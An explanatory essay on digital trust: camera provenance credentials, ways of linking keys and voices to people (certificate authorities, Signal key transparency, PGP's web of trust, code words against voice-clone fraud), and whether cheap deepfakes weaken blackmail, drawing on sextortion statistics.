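The more genuine photographs have camera credentials, the more suspicious a reader should be of a photograph without them. Suppose that forgers never manage to attach credentials to fakes. If 10% of genuine photographs are taken with credentials and 10% of those keep them when posted online, 99% of genuine photographs will reach readers without any. So will every fake, which means that missing credentials are almost no evidence of a fake. If both figures rose to 90%, only 19% of genuine photographs would lack credentials, and their absence would multiply the odds of a fake by about five. These figures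 are illustrative, but photographs today are probably much closer to the first case.

A missing record is more suspicious when there is a specific reason to expect one. The Android Authority article suggests being wary of a picture whose ordinary metadata names the Pixel 10 but which has no "captured with a camera" label. Even then, a harmless program may have removed the signed record and kept the ordinary metadata.

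Viewers who see a warning or no label may jump to the wrong conclusion, even though apps explain some of the labels' limits. YouTube's help page says that a missing label doesn't mean that someone altered the video. Sood notes that Google Messages shows users only the history attached to a file, not whether it is real or fake. Young and colleagues found general confusion about what these methods are for and what they can't do. They want C2PA or its members to support research into how people use and understand the labels, and to base a consistent design on the results.

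### Who gets believed

If most genuine pictures did have credentials, people who couldn't get them would be at a disadvantage. Gillmor and Stanley worry about someone in a developing country or a low-income neighbourhood who films the authorities abusing people but can't afford a phone that signs its recordings. Viewers who had come to expect credentials might dismiss the video. They might also dismiss recordings from someone who has modified their phone's operating system, since the phone may then fail the manufacturer's security checks.

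They also expect signing to concentrate power in a few companies. In their example, a child writes a good image-editing program at home, and a newspaper editor receives a picture that the program has signed. The editor has no way to know whether the child keeps the key secret or signs only honest edits. The editor is safer accepting only signatures from companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple, so journalists have to use those companies' tools.

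If the trusted tools run on a company's servers, users lose privacy too. Someone who has filmed police violence may want to keep the video private until the police give their account, to see whether they lie. A company that routinely complies with police requests might give them the video before then.

The Nikon case supports the concern about power. Nikon had good reason to revoke its certificates, but one decision by the company invalidated every customer's credentials. Apple could revoke only the images from one suspicious sensor, which would do less harm to other people, but Apple would still make the decision.

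C2PA hasn't answered the ACLU directly. In an overview of its specifications, C2PA (2025) describes the system as opt-in, intended for a wide range of people, organisations and devices, and designed with human rights in mind. C2PA itself therefore doesn't force anyone to sign, but employers or customers can still insist on credentials, and people may stop believing a witness's unsigned video.

Masnick (2026) cites an example from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. If she later sends reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, the provenance data could reveal who she is. Some cameras avoid this problem. Google, for example, manages the Pixel 10's certificates so that nobody can link its pictures to one another or to the person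 who took them (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). But that doesn't protect a photographer whose editing program adds their name afterwards.

Young and colleagues accept that secure provenance won't be possible in every case. They call for further research, agreement on how to display results and public education, so that people don't discredit genuine material just because it has no credentials. Version 2.3 of C2PA lets offline devices get certificates that reflect how secure each device is. A validator could show that a less secure camera had signed a picture while warning readers not to rely on it too much. This would help people with cheaper cameras, though their pictures would still be trusted less. Young and colleagues' report finds that conventional offline devices can't provide high-confidence results, and that trustworthy recording requires secure hardware.

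Gillmor and Stanley would rather rely on social context, such as who posted a video, whether that person has a reason to lie and whether anyone disputes it. They expect people to adapt to deepfakes, as they did to Photoshop. But people may adapt badly by distrusting genuine recordings, as Müller and Choong's listeners seem to have done.

Gregory, who has worked on these tools at WITNESS, thinks vulnerable witnesses need a way to prove their recordings are real. About fifteen years ago, in response to people dismissing genuine footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake, WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group that develops privacy software, began building the recording tools that became ProofMode. They argued that every camera should have such a mode. This would help most with the ACLU's concern if cheap phones had it as well as expensive ones. Witnesses could then choose whether to use it,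 but a newsroom that required signed footage would take away much of that choice.

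## How do people know whose key or voice it is?

A witness whose phone signs recordings may still have to show the newsroom who they are. Anyone can generate a key pair in a second and label it "Ana", so a valid signature from an unknown key doesn't identify the person behind it. There are four common ways to connect a key to a person: an authority can certify it, software can store the first key it receives for a contact, a service can publish its users' keys in a log, or acquaintances can vouch for one another's keys. Someone who hears a familiar voice on the phone also needs a way to confirm who is speaking.

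### Certificate authorities

A browser accepts a website's key if any authority on its list has certified it, and C2PA's trust list works similarly for cameras. For an ordinary website, the authority normally checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. Any authority can issue a certificate for any site, so an attacker needs to break into only one authority.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's report on the case, found that the intruder entered the network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The report identified 531 false certificates, including one that covered Google's websites. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the Google certificate, which somebody used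 for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The intruder had also tampered with the logs, so nobody could be sure of finding every false certificate, and genuine certificates from the same servers were no longer reliable.

Attackers can also get certificates by deceiving an authority's staff. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* describes how, in April 2026, someone sent DigiCert's support team malware disguised as a screenshot. The attacker then used a support analyst's access to obtain certificates that customers had ordered for signing software. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and linked 27 of them to the attacker. Criminals had already used 11 to sign malware.

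Authorities now record most website certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can look for any they didn't request, but this works only if somebody checks the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses without permission. The first dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare learned of them only around the start of September 2025. It found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

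### Keeping the first key

The DigiNotar attack came to light after Google's Chrome browser warned a user in Iran. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys to expect from Google, so it rejected the false one even though an authority had certified it.

Software can build such a list by itself. It stores the first key it receives from each contact and warns the user if the key later changes, an approach called trust on first use. If a witness has sent a newsroom good pictures for two years, all signed with the same key, the newsroom can be fairly sure that the next picture signed with that key comes from the same source, even if it doesn't know the witness's legal name.

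However, if an attacker supplies the first key, the software stores the attacker's key and warns about the real one. *Linux kernel releases PGP signatures* recommends trust on first use to people who find a web of trust too daunting. Its suggested command downloads a developer's key from kernel.org after checking the site's certificate, so the first download still relies on a certificate authority.

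Warnings about changed keys are also hard to interpret. In a messaging app, a contact's key can change because of an attack, but it is far more likely to change because they bought a new phone. The messaging app Signal lets two people check by comparing a long "safety number" in person or over another trusted channel, but according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*, almost nobody did. Vaziripour and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, tested similar checks in WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger with 36 pairs of people. Only 14% completed the check after a warning about possible threats. When the researchers also explained why the check mattered, 79% completed it, but they took a long time.

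### Public logs of keys

In August 2026 Signal introduced an automatic check, which Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, compares to a public ledger of addresses. Suppose Ben wants to confirm that he has Ana's real key:

1. When Ana registers, Signal adds an entry to a log linking her phone number to her public key. Signal obscures the contents so that auditors can't read them.
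2. Outside auditors check that each addition leaves the earlier entries unchanged, then sign the current state of the log.
3. Ana's phone regularly looks up her own number and checks that the log doesn't list a key she never had.
4. Ben taps "Verify automatically", and his phone checks that the log's entry for Ana's number matches the key he has.

Even with a billion entries, a search examines at most 30. Ana's phone follows the same search path as Ben's, so it checks the entry Ben relies on.

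If Signal's server gave Ben a false key, the key would either be missing from the log, in which case Ben's check would fail, or be in the log, where Ana's phone would find it. A dishonest server could try to show Ana and Ben different logs, but an honest auditor will sign only one. According to Trail of Bits (2026), a security company that runs one of the three auditing services, the app requires all three to have endorsed the log within the past seven days. A malicious server could therefore read messages for at most a week before users began to see warnings, so the log deters attacks more than it prevents them.

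The warnings are vague. If Ana's phone finds a strange key in the log, it displays a message that automatic verification is "currently unavailable". The feature can also be unavailable because a contact has changed their number or the phone's clock is wrong. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* tells users that a missing or changed status doesn't indicate a compromised chat. As a result, many people would probably ignore the warning during a real attack.

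A successful check shows that the key belongs to a phone number, but not who is holding the phone, and Signal states that the feature doesn't prevent impersonation. The check also doesn't work if Ben knows Ana only by her username, as may happen when a confidential source hides their number from a journalist. In that case, the two people still have to compare safety numbers. Meta launched its own version for Messenger in November 2025 (Meta, *Key transparency comes to Messenger*, 2025).

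### The web of trust

PGP, the email signing system that Stephen Farrell used, lets people vouch for each other's keys without a company or authority. They often meet at a "key-signing party". Suppose Ana and Ben each bring a printed hash of their public key to one. They check each other's passports, swap hashes and go home. Ana downloads Ben's key, confirms that its hash matches the printed one, and signs a statement that the key belongs to Ben. Carla, who already has Ana's key, can now accept Ben's without meeting him.

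Before accepting a key that Ana has signed, Carla has to judge whether Ana's own key is genuine, which PGP calls validity, and whether Ana is careful about whose keys she signs, which it calls owner trust. Carla may be certain which key belongs to her brother but know that he would sign any key without checking it. Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust Delegated Trust and Keyservers* explains that users set owner trust themselves, as either full or marginal. The software then accepts a new key if one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have signed it.

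Neither judgement is about whether the key's owner is honest in general. After hackers broke into kernel.org in 2011, developers of the Linux kernel built a web of trust to help restore access. In the debate about it, the kernel developer tglx (2011) insisted that a signature from Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, would show only who was using a key and would not be "a free ticket" to an account. The xz attacker later gained access through years of useful work, and no check on who owned a key would have revealed that the work was a trick.

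In the same debate, one participant in the thread *kernel.org status* argued that someone else's signature on a key gives you no proof of how carefully they checked, so reliable identity is "only one hop deep". This is too strong if you know the signer's habits, but it is about right for a stranger's signature.

### Why the web of trust stayed small

According to the wiki for GnuPG, the most widely used free version of PGP, rating other people's reliability takes a fair amount of work that most people don't want to do. If they don't do it, the software accepts only keys they have signed themselves, so the web of trust is useless to them.

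In a December 2025 mailing-list exchange, someone asked whether anything still used the web of trust. The answers were the developers of Debian, a version of Linux, and the Linux kernel developers. Both groups hold regular conferences and have work that requires members to keep the same key for years. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, new kernel developers need signatures from two existing ones, and a single Linux Foundation employee maintains all the keys by hand. The article says hundreds of smaller projects probably could not justify that effort. It adds that the web is useful only if everyone can see who has signed whose key, which publicly reveals who knows whom.

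People who can't attend key-signing meetings have trouble joining a trust network. When the kernel developers planned to sign keys at their 2011 summit, one of them pointed out that this would leave out everyone who wasn't going. Someone replied by suggesting finding a Debian developer nearby, but that doesn't help people in countries without any.

An attack in 2019 did further damage. PGP users commonly shared keys through SKS, a network of public keyservers where anyone could add a signature to anyone else's key. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor (2019) described how someone had attached about 55,000 bogus signatures to his key, which grew to 17 megabytes. The other target was Robert Hansen, whose key received more than twice as many signatures.

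GnuPG usually couldn't import the flooded key. If a user already had it, checking one Git signature took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one. Users who couldn't download an updated copy might also miss a notice that the owner had revoked the key. In *SKS Keyserver network attack*, Hansen warned that importing a poisoned key would probably break a vulnerable installation in ways that were hard to diagnose. In *Long-feared attack blows apart fragile system of trust*, he told PortSwigger that the design had seemed sound in the early 1990s and that people had known about its problems for well over a decade.

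Gillmor recommended a newer keyserver that doesn't distribute other people's signatures. This stopped the flooding but also removed the introductions that make up the web of trust. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised people to stop using keyservers altogether. GnuPG soon began ignoring other people's signatures on keys from keyservers. Groups that keep their own lists, such as the kernel developers, could carry on.

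### How far a chain of introductions reaches

Suppose each introduction has a 5% chance of being wrong, whether through a mistake about the key or bad judgement about the person. If Ana reaches a stranger through a chain of four introductions, the probability that all four are right is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, so the chain fails about 19% of the time.

A second chain helps a good deal if it is completely separate. Each chain fails with probability 0.185, so both fail with probability 0.185 × 0.185, or about 3%. But chains often overlap, because the same sociable people sign a lot of keys. If both chains start with the same introduction, an error there breaks both.

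| Introductions the two chains share | Probability that both chains fail |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4% |
| One | 6.9% |
| Two | 10.6% |
| Three | 14.5% |
| All four | 18.5% |

Adding more chains doesn't solve this. If all of them depend on one introduction, the failure rate can't fall below 5%.

A dishonest shared introducer is worse than a careless one. If both chains go through Carla and she is working for an attacker, she can invent everyone beyond her and make the two chains agree, so the second chain adds no protection against her. PGP's rule about three marginally trusted signers has the same weakness, because three people who looked at the same forged passport at the same party still count as three signers.

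### Crowds of false identities

An attacker can create a million keys and have them all sign one another. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many false identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that without a central authority such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

Something close to this has happened with PGP. In 2014 Richard Klafter and Eric Swanson made a look-alike of every key in the largest connected part of the web of trust, about 24,000 keys. Each copy had the same short ID as the original, and many people used short IDs to look up keys. The copies signed one another in the same pattern as the originals, and somebody later uploaded them to the keyservers. Counting signatures wouldn't have exposed the copies, but following introductions from a real acquaintance would have, because no real person had vouched for any of them.

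A trust network can use this scarcity of links from honest people to limit an attack. Suppose Ana's software starts with 1,000 places to give out. Each person it accepts takes one place and passes the rest to the people they have introduced. If an attacker tricks three honest people into introducing false identities, and 20 places pass through each introduction, the software will accept at most 60 false identities, whether the attacker has made a hundred or a million. To get more in, the attacker has to deceive more honest people.

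*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) uses random walks through the network to get a similar guarantee. In a network of a million people, it accepts roughly ten false identities for each link from an honest person to the attacker. It assumes that such links are rare and that honest people are well connected to one another. The first assumption fails on social networks, where Boshmaf and colleagues (2011) found that automated Facebook accounts could get up to 80% of their friend requests accepted. That assumption is safer in a network that requires people to meet. The second assumption hurts newcomers and isolated people, whose few links can make them look much like false identities.

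These methods limit the number of false identities, which helps against fake reviewers or voters but does little against an attacker who needs only one.

### Recognising a caller

Most people will never sign a key, but they decide whether to believe a voice on the phone. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged an AI voice clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

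In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message supposedly from the chief financial officer about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police thought the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage, since the fake participants gave orders but didn't really converse. An unexpected question might have exposed them, but that test would be less reliable today because software can now imitate a face and voice live.

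A similar attempt on Ferrari failed that July. According to Bloomberg, an executive received WhatsApp messages and then a call from someone imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his southern Italian accent. The caller asked for help with a confidential deal. The executive became suspicious and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

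That question worked because the answer was recent and private. The usual personal questions are much weaker. *It's No Secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) tested the questions that email providers then used for resetting passwords. Acquaintances whom participants wouldn't trust with their passwords guessed 17% of the answers, and participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. An AI system that has read someone's social media or stolen email could probably do better than an acquaintance.

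In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to confirm who is calling. It also told people to hang up on a suspicious call from a bank or other organisation, look up the number themselves and call back.

A code word works somewhat like the secret key that Ana and Ben used to authenticate messages. But Ana never sends the key, while anyone listening to the call hears the code word, so a family should change it after use. The caller has to be the one who says it, because a frightened parent who asks "Is the word *pineapple*?" has given it away.

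Calling back identifies a person by their phone number instead of their voice. It fails if the number came from the suspicious message or if the criminal has taken over the real person's phone account. It also requires the real person to answer. The number shown on an incoming call is no substitute for calling back, because callers can fake it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether families use their code words during a convincing fake emergency. The closest evidence comes from a study of bank websites that showed customers a picture they had chosen, as proof that the site was genuine. When Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) removed the picture in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, 23 of the 25 participants using their own bank accounts still typed in their passwords. Like the picture, a code word protects people only if they notice that it is missing, and a caller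 who claims to be hurt or under arrest gives them a reason not to ask.

Companies can require verification instead of leaving it to the employee's judgement. If the bank won't release a large payment until a second person has called the requester on a number already on file, a convincing video call isn't enough. The second person has to call even when the request seems obviously real, because otherwise a convincing fraudster could avoid the check.

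### Proving that someone is a person

Sometimes a website needs to know only that a user is a real person who hasn't already signed up many times. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a government or other trusted organisation issue each person one credential, stored on their own device. The holder uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records to track someone.

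This would make Sybil attacks much harder, since each false identity would use up somebody's credential. Attackers could still buy or rent credentials from people who need the money. If there are several issuers, one person may be able to get a credential from each. A credential also doesn't show who wrote a particular post, because its holder can let an AI agent use it.

The organisation that issues credentials has to make sure nobody gets two. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises with a device called the Orb. LF Decentralized Trust, which is developing an alternative, calls biometric databases an invitation to "privacy disaster". Its system would let two people exchange signed credentials privately to confirm that they know each other, while a community such as the kernel developers issues membership credentials. At a test event in 2026,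 200 attendees made more than 650 such connections in a day. This shows that the app is much easier to use than PGP, but connections made so quickly with strangers are weak evidence of identity.

The Linux Foundation's interest in the idea came partly from the xz attack. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), a talk given to kernel developers in October 2026, proposed replacing the kernel's web of trust with such a system and described it as ready to adopt. As of December 2026, the kernel doesn't appear to have adopted it. The system might not have stopped the xz attacker, who may well have been a real person entitled to one credential. A rule that developers must meet in person might have helped more, because the attacker would have had to send someone.

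### Organisations that vouch

Readers can't keep track of millions of keys, but they could manage a few dozen belonging to newspapers, archives and research groups. Starling Lab built its Authenticated Attributes tool for this purpose. An organisation that has investigated a picture signs a statement about, for example, where it was taken or whether someone edited it, and attaches the statement to the picture's hash. Anyone can then look up the hash and see which organisations have commented.

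The signature also protects statements that people pass on. If Ben tells Ana that Reuters has found a picture to be fake, she can check that Reuters signed that finding about that exact file. Reuters doesn't need to have taken the picture, so this works for old photographs and for pictures from cameras that can't sign. Reuters can also timestamp and discuss a picture without publishing it by signing its hash, which doesn't reveal the image.

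Ana still has to decide which organisations to believe, and a newspaper can sign an honest mistake. The signatures of established newspapers won't help people who distrust all of them. Recompressing the picture changes its hash, so Ana won't find the newspapers' statements if she looks up a recompressed copy.

A newspaper can vouch for a witness without publishing their name, which helps someone who can't safely hold a key or whose phone doesn't sign recordings. But the newspaper has to find the witness and have time to investigate, and it will do that for very few people who film something. The alternatives exclude many of the same people. Government credentials require identity papers, and key-signing parties usually do too, and often require travel. A refugee without a passport, filming in a town that no foreign reporter visits, may have only neighbours to vouch for them, whom a distant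 editor doesn't know either.

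## Would deniable evidence weaken blackmail?

Easily made fakes ought to weaken blackmail. If anyone could have made a compromising video, strangers have more reason to doubt it, and the person who holds it has less to threaten with. The same doubt would be a problem for a witness to a crime, who needs strangers to believe a recording.

People call this idea blackmail inflation, by analogy with money, which buys less when a government prints too much of it. The phrase goes back at least to May 2020, when Peter Limberg used it as the title of a podcast episode on the website CultState. Schneier's *The “Incriminating Video” Scam* (2025) is a blog post about emails whose senders claim to have secretly filmed the recipient. One commenter made a similar prediction there, that the scam would die out once nobody could tell deepfakes from real footage.

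The argument has five steps:

1. A threat to publish works because the audience would believe the material.
2. Cheap, convincing fakes make the audience less likely to believe it.
3. Victims know this, so they fear publication less.
4. They therefore refuse to pay, or pay less.
5. Blackmailers earn less, and some of them give up.

If this is right, it protects people with real secrets as well as people without any, since the audience can't tell them apart.

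### A worked example

Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish an intimate video of Ben with a client. If everyone were certain that the affair happened, Ben would get divorced and lose his job, which would cost him $50,000. Assume that his expected loss is proportional to how likely people think the affair is. People who hear the accusation without any evidence think there is a 10% chance that it is true.

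The effect of the video depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely such a video is to turn up if the affair happened than if it didn't. Suppose half of all true accusations come with a video but, while fakes are hard to make, only one in 200 false accusations comes with one. The ratio is then 0.5 / 0.005 = 100. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The video multiplies these odds by 100, giving 100 to 9, so belief rises from 10% to 100/109, or about 92%.

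Now suppose anyone can make a fake in minutes, and a quarter of false accusations come with one. The ratio drops to 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, so the odds become 2 to 9 and belief reaches 2/11, or 18%. The threat to Ben falls from about $46,000 to about $9,000. It can't fall below $5,000, because even if the video adds no evidence, he still faces the bare accusation.

The argument works well so far, but suppose Ben would also suffer $20,000 of harm even if nobody believed the video, because colleagues would watch it and he would have to discuss it with his wife and employer.

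| | Belief | Loss that depends on belief | Loss that doesn't | Total threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are hard to make | 92% | $46,000 | $20,000 | $66,000 |
| Fakes are easy to make | 18% | $9,000 | $20,000 | $29,000 |

The threat now falls by 56% instead of 80%. Ben still has good reason to pay a few thousand dollars if he thinks paying will work.

Fakes also increase the number of possible victims. Suppose ten people in a town of 1,000 have affairs that somebody has filmed. Without fakes, a blackmailer can threaten only those ten. If half of them pay $5,000 each, the blackmailer collects $25,000. With fakes, the blackmailer can threaten all 1,000 at almost no extra cost. If only one in 20 pays, and pays only $500, the blackmailer still collects $25,000. The price and the share of victims who pay have both fallen by 90%, as the theory of blackmail inflation predicts, but 50 people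 have paid instead of five.

The figures show that compromising material could lose most of its value without blackmail becoming less profitable, but they are invented, so they can't show which effect is larger in practice.

### Do people believe the denial?

Looking closely at a video does little to show whether it is real. Going by Shykula and colleagues' test, a viewer's impression that a clip is genuine multiplies the odds that it is genuine by only 1.6.

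But Ben's problem is what people believe, and many of them may not know how good fakes have become. Judging by Reitinger and colleagues' courtroom survey, his denial will be much more persuasive to people who do know.

The denial is poor evidence, because guilty people make it too. As another reader of Schneier's blog wrote, "Of course you'll claim it's fake, but who wouldn't?" The audience has to rely on what it knows about Ben, fakes and the accuser.

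Victims also have to predict all this while someone is threatening them. A calm adult might expect the audience to be sceptical, but a blackmailer tries to prevent calm reasoning by setting a short deadline. Some victims may not even be sure that a fake is fake. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes an experiment in which people saw doctored video of themselves cheating in a gambling game. Some signed false confessions, and many invented plausible reasons why they might have cheated. Someone who was drunk on the night in question could be similarly unsure whether a blackmailer's video is real.

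### Harm without belief

The philosophers Rini and Cohen retell a legend about Lyndon Johnson, which they think is almost certainly untrue. Johnson, losing a race for Congress, tells an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. The aide objects that nobody will believe it. Johnson knows that, but he wants to make his opponent deny it.

The same trick would be harder to ignore with a deepfake. Comedians would joke about the video and interviewers would hint at it until the politician had to hold a press conference. Rini and Cohen argue that this harms the politician even if everyone accepts the denial at once, because someone has wrongly forced them to speak. They call this "illocutionary harm", after the philosophical term for what a person does in saying something, such as promising or denying.

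They consider this a kind of harm that doesn't reduce to distress or a damaged reputation. Critics could reasonably disagree, but that makes little difference to blackmail, because people will also pay to avoid distress.

Deniability helps only people who are willing to make the denial, and denial is especially difficult when a fake shows something true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi had not publicly come out. For several years she avoided the subject with reporters, and respectable publications left the subject alone. Rini and Cohen imagine that someone had instead made a deepfake in which she announced that she was a lesbian. The press would have reported it as news unless she objected, so she would have had to either lie or confirm it.

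Sexual deepfakes can humiliate people without deceiving anyone. Members of the online forum that gave deepfakes their name requested videos of particular actresses, knowing they would be fake. Rini and Cohen describe this as "virtual domination", in which the maker treats a real person as a toy. *Deepfakes at face value* argues that a deepfake can be wrong even when it causes no harm, because people have a legitimate interest in controlling how others use their image. This ethical argument doesn't show that anyone would pay to prevent such a video, though someone who feels violated by one might well do so.

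Traditional laws also fit known fakes badly. Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation, but a video that everyone recognises as fake may not count as a statement of fact. Harassment law often requires repeated conduct, but a single upload can do lasting damage. Newer laws deal with fakes directly. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to threaten someone with the publication of certain fake intimate images, but only if a reasonable viewer couldn't distinguish them from real ones, so it may not cover an obvious fake that still humiliates its target.

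Rini and Cohen accept that rumours, forged letters and edited tapes could always cause these harms, but a jealous colleague or a bored teenager can now cause them with an ordinary computer.

Supporters of the deniability argument could reply that the humiliation would also fade if fakes became common enough. If everybody had a fake nude picture online, one more might hardly matter. This is possible, but people would have to change how they feel about such pictures as well as what they believe about them. People whose pictures circulated before attitudes changed would still be humiliated.

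### Real secrets leave other traces

Ben may have left a hotel bill, phone records or a receipt for a present. A blackmailer who knows about a real affair can mention these, and the audience can check them. Suppose a hotel bill is 20 times as likely to exist if the affair happened, and is independent of the video. The odds become 1/9 × 2 × 20, or 40 to 9, and belief rises to 82%. The threat that depends on belief returns to about $41,000, close to where it was before fakes were common.

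A stolen email with a valid signature from Ben's mail provider would also help the blackmailer. Someone who invents an affair has to guess the details or fake those too. AI can collect details about Ben's workplace, friends and holidays from social media and make a false story sound well informed, but it can't put a genuine payment on his bank statement.

Deniability therefore works best for secrets that leave no trace except the recording. It is less useful against someone who knows the victim. *New data reveals the devastating toll of sextortion on kids* reports that in a survey of young people by the child-safety charity Thorn, threats were often more credible and more damaging when the victim knew the person making them offline. Such a person may know things that outsiders can check, and may already have met the victim's family and friends.

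### A spouse isn't a court

Ben's wife may already suspect an affair. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of one before she sees the video, a likelihood ratio of 2 raises her belief to 67%. A ratio of 100 would have raised it to 99%. Easily made fakes have reduced her certainty, but probably not enough to save the marriage.

An employer may act once belief crosses some threshold instead of weighing the loss in proportion to belief. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. Cheap fakes lower belief from 92% to 18%, so a case that relied on the video would fail instead of succeeding. But an employer who moves people away from clients whenever the chance of misconduct is at least 15% would move Ben in either case.

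This can be worse for innocent people. If a cautious employer acts on an 18% chance that a recording is real, a fake is enough to damage someone's career even though the employer thinks it is probably fake. Employers could reduce the problem by refusing to act on anonymous recordings without other evidence, which would also protect some employees who had done something wrong.

### Victims who have no secret

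Blackmailers used to need a secret, or at least a victim who might have one. The emails Schneier discusses threatened people with videos that probably didn't exist. Now the sender can attach a fake to show the victim what other people could see.

Someone blackmailed with a fake can go to the police with nothing to confess, while people with real secrets often can't ask for help without revealing them. Once fakes are common, people with real secrets can also ask for help and say that the material is fake. This may be the best version of the deniability argument, because victims could get help more easily even if the public would believe the material.

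The evidence on whether more victims now seek help is mixed. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of online child exploitation in the United States, received more than 5,700 reports directly from victims in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. But Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026) found that preteens were less likely than in past years to tell anyone or get in-person support after an online sexual experience, often because they feared shame and judgement. Neither source reports whether the existence of deepfakes influenced victims' decisions.

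In another kind of extortion, the criminal deceives the victim by cloning a relative's voice and claiming that the relative is in danger. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts reported losses from such "distress" scams at more than $5 million in 2025. Greater awareness of fakes helps directly here, because only the victim has to doubt the voice. A parent who does can hang up and call the child.

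### What the sextortion figures show

The best data on image-based blackmail are about sextortion, which means extorting someone by threatening to release sexual images, whether real or fabricated. Many victims are minors, usually teenagers.

Reports of sextortion show no sign of the fall we would expect if fakes had already made it unprofitable. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. NCMEC (2026) counted more than 50,000 reports of sextortion for money in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. Part of that rise may come from a 2024 US law that requires online companies to report the enticement of children, the category that includes sextortion, and part from greater public awareness.

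The FBI also gives losses by age. The averages below come from dividing the losses by the number of complaints.

| Age | Sextortion complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
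| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

These averages include people who paid nothing, and the table doesn't show how many paid. A few large losses may also account for much of the total. But the sums suggest that many blackmailers ask for far less than victims would give to prevent publication. If Ben's blackmailer wants $500, the price hardly depends on whether the threat is worth $66,000 or $29,000.

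Paying is worth nothing to Ben unless it makes publication less likely, whether fakes are rare or common. If it reduces the chance of publication by one percentage point, it is worth $660 to him when fakes are rare and $290 when they are common. NCMEC tells families that paying or cooperating rarely stops the blackmail, and that children should get help before deciding what to do. If victims believe this advice, it could reduce payments more than any doubt about whether the images are real would.

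#### How many of the images are fake?

Estimates of the share of fakes differ widely. In the FBI's figures for 2025, 1,764 of 89,129 extortion complaints (2.0%) mentioned AI. *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,953 Australians aged 16 to 18, of whom 220 had experienced sexual extortion. Of those victims, 41.4% said the material had been digitally manipulated, and another 6.8% didn't know whether it had.

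The two figures measure different things. The FBI's category covers all kinds of extortion, and a complaint counts only if it mentions AI. Some complainants may have meant that AI wrote the messages, and others may not have recognised a fake. The Australian question covers any digital manipulation, which could include ordinary editing of a genuine picture. Its respondents came from paid survey panels, and Wolbers and colleagues caution against applying the results to the wider population. The true share of AI fakes could be well above 2%, but the Australian survey doesn't show that it is close to 41%.

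Victims don't seem to lose less money when AI is involved. The average loss was $1,667 for extortion complaints that mentioned AI and $1,374 for all extortion complaints. This is weak evidence against blackmail inflation, because the AI cases may differ in other ways and a few large payments could explain the gap.

Some larger numbers are poor measures of blackmail. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million came from Amazon and concerned possible abuse images in AI training data. About 182,000 of the others involved people who had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) reports a 1,325% increase in NCMEC's AI-related reports from 2023 to 2024, but that figure also covers AI-related reports of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often blackmailers used fakes.

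#### Distress and speed

Threats often come quickly. In the Australian survey, 45.9% of victims received the first one less than a day after first contact. NCMEC told Axios that it had noticed the blackmail of children getting much faster in late 2023. Few teenagers threatened this quickly will stop to estimate how sceptical their classmates would be.

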